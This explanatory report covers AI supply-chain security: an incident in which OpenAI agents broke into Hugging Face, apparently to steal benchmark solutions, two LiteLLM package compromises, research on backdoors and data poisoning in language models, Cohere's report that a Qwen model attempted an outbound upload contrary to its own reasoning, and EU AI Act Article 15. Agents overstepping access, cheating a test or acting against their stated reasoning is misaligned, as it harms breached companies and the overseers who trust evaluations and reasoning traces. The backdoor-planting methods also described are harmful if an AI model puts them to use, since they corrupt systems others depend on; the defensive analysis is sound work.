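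The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the dataset exploited this process to run code on one of the company's machines. The company published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The timeline's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, describes two weaknesses. One let a dataset read files on the machine processing it, which gave the agents passwords, access tokens and some source code. The other let a template in the dataset's settings run any code the agents wanted. The template language was Jinja, so the attack was much like those that threaten people who download models from Hugging Face.

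The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services from that machine and moved into several internal clusters. They also got into the systems that manage the company's own source code. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. The agents sent results out through Hugging Face's API and through datasets they controlled, as JFrog's credential thief would try to do four months later.

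According to the timeline, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on the test OpenAI had set them by stealing the solutions. The agents also read some records of customers' searches in datasets.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or hosted app, and said it had verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the agents lacked the access to publish one. Hugging Face also depended on the logs it could recover, and deciphered most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted commands. The evidence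 against tampering is still fairly good, because investigators had part of the attackers' own logs and altering public models would not have helped the agents with their test. The same access would have been far more dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to spread malware.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, it did not know whose agents were responsible. By then it had rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The connection emerged almost by chance. OpenAI had investigated its agents' behaviour and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now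 we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) cites a report for the length of that delay, which fits if the count starts from the weekend of 11 July.

The safeguards on commercial models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading models through their APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

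The security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act covers breaking into a company's servers, but its main offences require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Act is therefore a poor fit for cases where a company carelessly lets its software break into another company's servers.

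### Checks for hubs and users

Hubs can scan every upload and block downloads of files they believe to be malicious, instead of only showing a warning. A scanner that allows only approved functions is safer than one that forbids a list of dangerous ones, because attackers keep finding functions that the list leaves out. Newer PyTorch versions also allow only approved functions when they load a pickle. For GGUF files, Malspark has published a free scanner that examines the template and any data after the weights without running either, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Users can also replace the template in the file with one they have read.

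Software that loads models normally fetches the latest version of a repository, but users can protect themselves against later changes by pinning the exact version they have checked. Someone who had pinned Mir2k's model on 25 November would have kept the clean template after the account added the malicious one. They would still have had the hidden program on their disk, because the pinned version already contained it. Pinning also blocks later fixes, so users have to check and pin the new version when the publisher repairs something.

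A digital signature lets users check where a file came from. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NHIMG recommends requiring this kind of verifiable link between a trusted release and the exact file a company runs. Signing would be most useful after a break-in at a hub, because the intruder could replace both a model and the hash shown beside it but could not sign the replacement without the publisher's secret key. This works only if publishers keep the secret key away from the hub and users know which public key to expect. A signature also can't show that a model is safe, since Mir2k could have signed its malware too.

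Because any of these checks can fail, ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have stopped the credential-stealing malware JFrog reported from sending anything out. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could also load each new model first on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or applicants' data. If the model passes, the vendor can store its own copy and run the tool from that, so that a later break-in at the hub or a malicious update to the repository would not affect it. This is practical for a base model, which seldom changes, but the ordinary code packages around it need frequent security updates.

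## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool adds a short summary of each candidate, written by a hosted model such as Claude or GPT. Each provider's API is slightly different, so the vendor's programmers might install LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that lets an application call more than 100 providers' models in one format. Twice in 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

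### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, a server that passes on requests from all of a company's applications and tracks their cost. Providers recognise a paying customer by an API key, which works like a long password, and the gateway stores the company's keys for all its providers in one database. 박 (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, points out that an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets the keys to every model account it uses. Thieves can then run models on those accounts at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking.

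Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the open internet, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default key or no key. An attacker could break into those gateways one at a time, but a malicious version of the library reaches many companies at once, including well-defended ones. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month in March 2026, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

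Python programmers get most of their libraries from PyPI, a public repository, using a tool called pip. A fresh installation gets the newest version of a library unless the programmer asks for a particular one, so anyone who can publish under the name "litellm" can run code on every computer that installs the next version. Build servers are especially exposed because they often reinstall a project's packages each time they test it.

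### March 2026: a stolen upload token

*Security Townhall Updates*, a report by LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and technology chief, Jaff, traces the first compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own software. Attackers had tampered with Trivy and used it to steal the token that allowed uploads to PyPI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026), the attack did not come through LiteLLM's source repository on GitHub.

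The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malware in the first version ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. The second version added a `.pth` file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the malware also ran with Python programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The malware collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, API keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

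A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI, according to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The project owner's account then closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* attributes both actions to the attackers, who had taken over maintainers' accounts.

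Dholakia and Jaff write that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. However, Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. If that discovery prompted the quarantine, the first version was available for over an hour.

In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the March versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from affected organisations had leaked online. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, publicly connected a breach to LiteLLM. It told TechCrunch at the end of March that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Tracing any particular loss to LiteLLM is difficult because a company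 that also used Trivy could have lost its keys through either.

Martin (2026) reports that the March campaign was later linked to the hacking group TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two alleged members (*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

### October 2026: a key that nobody cancelled

Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes the new release system that LiteLLM introduced on 30 March. Security scans now ran in isolated environments, and a separate repository handled releases, which would make it harder for a compromised scanner to reach the publishing credentials. LiteLLM also replaced its stored upload token with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives an approved build process a temporary credential for each release. It also began signing the gateway's Docker container images and prevented changes to their release tags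 on Docker Hub.

According to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the second compromise began less than two months later. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental server for AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and decided to cancel the exposed keys, but never cancelled the master key.

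The agents on that server needed a GitHub token to submit code, and LiteLLM had given the server an unrestricted one that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the server and took the token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub did not ask for a second authentication step, because it issues such tokens to people who have already completed one.

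The attacker then added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories to send out any secrets the build system held, including two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found traces of these jobs that could have warned LiteLLM well before the malicious release.

Next the attacker tried to make the release system build its package from a repository they controlled. They couldn't get the necessary approvals, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. Normally, one engineer starts a release and an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Wang says the owner's token would have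 let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI just before 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Seven minutes later, malicious images appeared on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry. Researchers at the security firm Upwind were the first to report the malware, according to 박, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. The package was unavailable from 13:23, but the last Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

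Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that this malware also ran whenever Python started. It took browser passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools, and on a gateway it copied every provider key in the database. It encrypted all this and sent it to litellm.dev, a domain registered eight days earlier to resemble LiteLLM's real one, litellm.ai. On Linux and macOS, a second program let the attacker run further commands. Users had to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, because pip is itself a Python program and running it could set off the malware again.

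The published lists of what the malware took include Hugging Face tokens, which a thief could use to download a company's private models. The lists do not include model weights.

Martin cites the security firm Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. The count includes automated copies, so it doesn't measure how many machines ran the malware. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this version, and the attacker remained unidentified. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

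| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Compromised security scanner | Master key exposed in May |
| What the attackers controlled | Token for uploading to PyPI | LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and release system |
| Malicious releases | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI | 1.107.0 on PyPI, Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes by LiteLLM's account, possibly over an hour | 1 hour 43 minutes |
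| First report | FutureSearch, after a crash | Upwind |

### Why the new controls failed

The controls from March made it harder to publish a package without going through LiteLLM's release system, but in October the attacker used that system to publish malware. PyPI accepted the malware because it came from the approved build process. The Docker images had genuine signatures, so a customer who checked the signatures would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key. This leaves no signing key to steal, but it would not stop an attacker who can make the release system sign malware.

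Comparing each package with the official source on GitHub could have caught both attacks, since the malware was not in that source. LiteLLM now contains compiled code, which makes an exact comparison harder, but the October package had three extra Python files that should have stood out.

### What would have protected users

Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would have avoided both attacks. According to LiteLLM, the official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because it pinned its packages. Pinning a package's hash as well as its version makes the installer reject an altered file with the same version number. Docker users need to pin the image's hash, because a tag can move to a different image. LiteLLM's *April Townhall Updates* said that "stable" releases were meant to follow seven days of production testing, but in October the tag `main-stable` pointed to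 the malware within minutes of the malware's publication.

Pinning also blocks fixes, as it does with downloaded models. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later one. In April it disclosed a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 that could expose the gateway's database to attackers. Users who stayed pinned to 1.82.6 were safe from the malware but exposed to this flaw.

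A company can also refuse any version that has been public for less than a set period, such as a week. Even a one-day wait would have been enough here, because all three malicious versions were gone within hours. But waiting would also delay urgent fixes. Six days before the October attack, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported that users should patch LiteLLM immediately. The security firm Sysdig, cited by Penligent, found that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw disclosed in April about 36 hours after the warning spread. A company can make exceptions for security fixes, but then someone has to check each one. Waiting also works only if someone else finds the malware first, and in March that happened because a bug crashed a user's machine.

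Short-lived keys would have helped LiteLLM most. The master key was exposed for 136 days before the attacker used it, so a key that expired after a month would have been useless to them. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes a similar mistake at Zeabur, a hosting company breached in the same month. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, and the company had missed them when it replaced its credentials after an earlier breach. If LiteLLM's users had used cloud credentials that last an hour, the thief would have had less time to use them, although malware that was still running could have collected new ones. The drawback of short-lived keys is that software has to renew them automatically, and it stops working if the renewal fails.

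A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions, including the components that other components bring in. SBOMs would have helped companies find out whether they were affected, though they would not have stopped the malware. Many people had LiteLLM only because another package depended on it, according to HackerNoon's March article *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, Neely (2026) asks whether anyone at a company could list the systems that used such a component and the keys that would need changing. An SBOM helps identify the systems but not the keys. An SBOM for the finished CV-ranking tool would also miss a programmer's laptop that had briefly installed the malicious version. Build tools can generate SBOMs automatically, so most of the work is keeping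 them current and searching them after an attack is reported.

Neely observes that the October incident "involved no model at all", and the same is true of the March one. The attackers used ordinary features of Python and GitHub, and could have attacked a package for accounting software the same way. Machine learning mainly affected what they could steal, since access to models is now valuable. Article 15(5) of the AI Act names attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and model poisoning, so a compromised package fits more easily under general cybersecurity laws, some of which require manufacturers to list and check their components.

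## Hidden behaviour in third-party models and training data

The malicious LiteLLM packages and the poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face contained harmful instructions that anyone who opened them could read. A backdoor in a model's weights contains no such instructions, because the unwanted behaviour is spread over numbers that the model learned in training. Neither the model file nor the code that loads it contains anything malicious. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could therefore check every line of its software and still sell a tool that favours anyone who knows the right phrase.

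### What a backdoor does

Let f be the model that honest training would have produced, and g the model that the vendor received. On ordinary inputs, g gives the same or almost the same outputs as f. But the attacker has a method A that changes any input x slightly, so that g(A(x)) is whatever output the attacker wants. In the ranking tool, the trigger might be the words "keen amateur lepidopterist", which A would add to a CV to make it score 100 out of 100.

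An attacker who can only poison data cannot change the model directly. They might add weak applicants to the hiring records, each with the trigger in their CV and marked as having got an interview. These applicants have little in common except the trigger, so the model learns to rely on it. An attacker who poisons a model trains it themselves and has full control over the data and the weights.

Neither route necessarily takes much data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Wan and others in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

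A good backdoor also responds only to its exact trigger. Researchers test how often the trigger works, whether the model behaves normally without it, and whether the model behaves normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger. If "keen amateur entomologist" also produced a perfect score, someone would be more likely to find the backdoor by accident.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

The vendor will probably test the tool on CVs kept out of training and compare the scores with recruiters' decisions. If the trigger occurs by chance in one CV in a million, a test on 10,000 CVs has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the trigger appears, the result is one strange score among 10,000, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

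Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it can be anything, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token triggers.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company could profit from a backdoor. A bank pays the company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company has built in a backdoor. The company then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

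### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a language model's training text, such as 0.1%, to poison it through the open web. This was reassuring because larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to control a very large amount of it.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, showed that the assumption was wrong for at least some backdoors. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

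The planted behaviour was harmless. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down.

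With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training for every size of model. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made almost no difference:

| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
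| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

A plausible reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the model's learned tendency to produce gibberish after the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

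Writing 250 web pages is easy, but getting them into a developer's training data is harder because developers filter what they collect. Attackers still have large opportunities to do so. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

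The researchers tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, starting from a checkpoint halfway through its training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, although packing many of them into the same training batch made the attack less efficient.

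### What the experiment leaves open

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to learn but not useful to most attackers. One that makes a coding agent insert a subtle flaw when it works for a particular company would be much more useful, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether it would take 250 poisoned documents or far more. Their largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is also small by the standards of leading developers. The number of documents needed stayed about the same from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to expect something similar in larger models, but the experiment does not establish the number for a much larger one.

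The researchers did plant one harmful behaviour, at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with dangerous requests when the trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The models otherwise performed about as well as ones fine-tuned on clean data. This experiment is probably the more relevant one for the vendor of the ranking tool. It means that if a few hundred doctored hiring records are enough to plant a backdoor in the tool, buying ten times as many clean records would not protect it.

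It is unclear how well a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later ones, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The earlier evidence they cite is mixed. Zhang and others found in 2024 that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived such training, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less text than usual for their size. Hubinger and others found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted theirs after the first stage.

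### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no scanner can catch every backdoor if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They gave two constructions of undetectable backdoors, which differ in how closely the inspector can examine the model.

In the first, the inspector can only send inputs and see the answers. The attacker uses a digital signature, the same tool that lets users check who published a file, and treats every input as a message followed by a space for a signature. A small network added alongside the original model checks whether the signature is valid for that message. If it is, the added network gives the answer the attacker wants; otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

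In a CV, the message might be the text and the signature might be hidden in spacing that no recruiter would notice. The attacker can sign any CV with their secret key. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Forgery is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes. Someone who saw a few doctored CVs still could not make another, because each signature is valid for only one message.

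This construction does not hide the added network from someone who opens the model and studies its weights. The second one does, but it works only for much simpler models. One example is a network with a single hidden layer, which decides by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a bell curve and then fits only the wᵢ to the data. The attacker also fits only the wᵢ, but first picks a secret key k and draws each gᵢ at random in a way that makes gᵢ·k very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −1.5. If an applicant adds k to their input, every cosine's angle changes by a half turn, plus or minus some full turns, so every cosine changes sign. Suppose three hidden units contributed −0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, a total of −0.7, and the bank's model rejected the loan. With k added, they contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, the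 total becomes 0.7, and the model approves the loan.

Anyone who knows k can see the pattern by computing gᵢ·k for every unit. Without k, an inspector has far too many directions to check, and in each one they try, the numbers look like ordinary random draws from a bell curve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, even with all the weights and the training data, any efficient method of telling the two kinds of network apart would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The backdoor also defeats a popular family of "spectral" detectors, which look for the statistical traces that poisoned examples tend to leave inside a model.

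### How well the theory fits real attackers

The proof shows what an attacker could do in principle, but real attacks on language models differ from it. The construction that hides from a full inspection covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and never trained. Training a language model repeatedly adjusts the weights of dozens of layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

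The attacker in the proof also trains the model. That describes a dishonest contractor or someone who publishes a doctored model on a hub, but not a stranger who edits web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them as training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable.

The theorem rules out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor, but a scanner could still find most of the backdoors that people actually plant. Attackers have little need for cryptography while planting an odd phrase in 250 training documents is enough to get a backdoor past the usual tests. The distinction has some legal relevance because Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to detect poisoning.

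### Removing a backdoor, or living with it

If the vendor can't find a backdoor, it might still be able to train it away. Souly and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models that switched to German. The trigger worked almost every time at first, and its success rate fell slowly as they trained the models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, several times as long as it had taken to plant the backdoor. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they could not explain the pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. They conclude that clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. However, a vendor that doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to stop training.

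An attacker who controls the model can also prepare for fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same function but ordinary training has no effect on it. A vendor that fine-tuned such a model on its hiring records would soon notice that nothing had changed. But most natural versions of the signature-checking network resist training without being rebuilt, so an attacker could presumably leave the rest of the model trainable.

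Filtering the data before training avoids some of these difficulties. Documents full of random tokens are easy to spot, but subtler poison is not. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and others, who taught a model to give a chosen response to a secret prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences that don't require detecting a backdoor. A customer could demand a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Since their second attack tampers only with the random numbers used in training, the customer would have to supply those numbers or have them checked too. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and this approach makes sense only if the customer already knows how to train the model and is only renting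 the hardware.

Alternatively, the bank could add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change no longer matters. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change, and too much noise makes the model less accurate on honest applications. It is hard to add small amounts of noise to text, but the vendor of the ranking tool could do something similar by reducing every CV to a fixed form, with fields for qualifications and years in each job, before passing it to the model. This would remove most odd phrases and hidden spacing, but also anything unusual that makes a good applicant stand out.

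### Cohere's accusation against Qwen

In October 2026 a dispute between two developers showed how hard it is to tell a planted behaviour from an accidental one. On 26 October the Canadian company Cohere reported, in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing. Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than three million times since August. Many companies choose open-weight models because they expect that a model running on their own machines can't send data elsewhere.

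Cohere is not a neutral source. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), it competes with Qwen and sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI". In the same post, Cohere called on governments to set requirements for where models come from.

Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, describes a test in which Cohere ran a Qwen3.8 model as an agent with command-line access. The test used CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects a common attack, in which someone downloads a malicious script with the tool `curl` and runs it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings,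 and used `curl` to try to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection. The string contained none of the information the model had just gathered.

When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule. Across all its tests, such behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000. Cohere pointed out that a service with ten million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 cases weekly. A tester would need at least 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing one.

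To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own earlier command and let it complete the rest hundreds of times. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that 23% to 36% of the completions targeted an address from which servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%. Because Cohere supplied the beginning of each network command, these figures don't show how often the model would start one itself.

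Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, and it is not known to have replied publicly since.

Other specialists offered more innocent explanations. Some thought the model was testing harmless network activity to see what its rule would have to detect. This fits a task about `curl`, but the rule was meant to catch a downloaded file being run, and the model attempted an upload. A habit left over from training would explain the upload better. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated computer systems and reward them for completing tasks there. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that the model could have picked up the habit if Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud. Cohere accepts that this is possible. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said that Cohere's own models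 had also tried to get out of their test environments, and that intent was very hard to determine.

The evidence for a deliberate backdoor is weak. Cohere found no trigger, and the prompt that preceded the upload normally produced a correct answer. A test string sent once in 100,000 calls would also be of little use to a spy. When VentureBeat checked the address, Alibaba's cloud returned a message that no such storage existed, though it may have existed during the test. According to Cornelißen, the 64 addresses in Cohere's published material include hosts at Amazon and Microsoft as well as Alibaba. A backdoor with an undiscovered trigger is still possible, as it is with any model.

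Cohere published one full record of the behaviour, which stops before the result of the upload, and a script for repeating the completion test. The script begins just before the web address, so running it would not reproduce the original event. Franzen was still calling for independent replication on the day of the announcement. Cohere had published no comparable results for other models, including its own, so nobody can say whether Qwen is unusual. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst nevertheless said that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", which makes a single published case sound like a trait of Qwen models in general.

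The precautions are the same whatever the cause. Cornelißen recommends blocking all outgoing connections from an agent except those its task needs, blocking the address that issues access keys, and recording every command, including those that fail. Reading the agent's reasoning is no substitute, since in this case the agent did the opposite of what it had said in its reasoning. A tool that only scores CVs needs no command line and hardly any network access. Without them, its model could not upload anything, although a trigger phrase in a CV would still work.

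## Article 15 of the EU AI Act: cybersecurity of high-risk systems

The vendor of the CV-ranking tool has commercial reasons to prevent backdoors in its model and theft of its weights. From December 2027 it will also have a legal duty to keep the tool secure. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for this. Article 15(5) contains most of the detail. It names poisoned data and poisoned models but not model theft or compromised code packages, so its effect on those depends on how one interprets a few general phrases.

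### When the duty starts

Article 15 was due to apply to hiring tools and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that to 2 December 2027 and set a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a system placed on the market before the date the requirements apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore sell it to new customers for years without meeting Article 15. A tool intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. Replacing the base model would probably count as a significant change, but a routine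 security patch probably would not.

### The three sentences of Article 15(5)

The cybersecurity paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 15* page opens with a general rule that high-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting a vulnerability in the system. Many attacks on the ranking tool clearly fall under this rule. An applicant whose trigger phrase turns a poor score into a perfect one alters an output. Someone who floods the tool with CVs designed to take as long as possible to process alters its performance, and an intruder who runs other programs on its server alters its use.

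An engineer at the vendor who plants a backdoor or takes the weights home isn't obviously one of the "third parties" in Article 15, although the experts RAND interviewed considered insiders a major risk. It is harder to say whether the phrase covers suppliers. Suppose Alibaba had deliberately planted the upload behaviour that Cohere reported in Qwen, although the evidence that it did so is weak. Alibaba was entitled to train its own model as it liked, but nobody had authorised it to interfere with other companies' systems. A court would probably treat such a supplier as an unauthorised third party, because otherwise the duty would not cover the attacker best placed to poison a model.

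Article 15 limits what a provider must do by requiring technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that the Act addresses only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They also point out that nobody can foresee every attack and that attackers adapt to each defence. The provider therefore has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, given the system's purpose and the state of the art, but does not have to eliminate it.

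The paragraph ends by requiring providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks on "AI specific vulnerabilities": data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The list isn't exhaustive, because the measures only have to "include" these. Nolte and colleagues note that "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning research and suggest reading it as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

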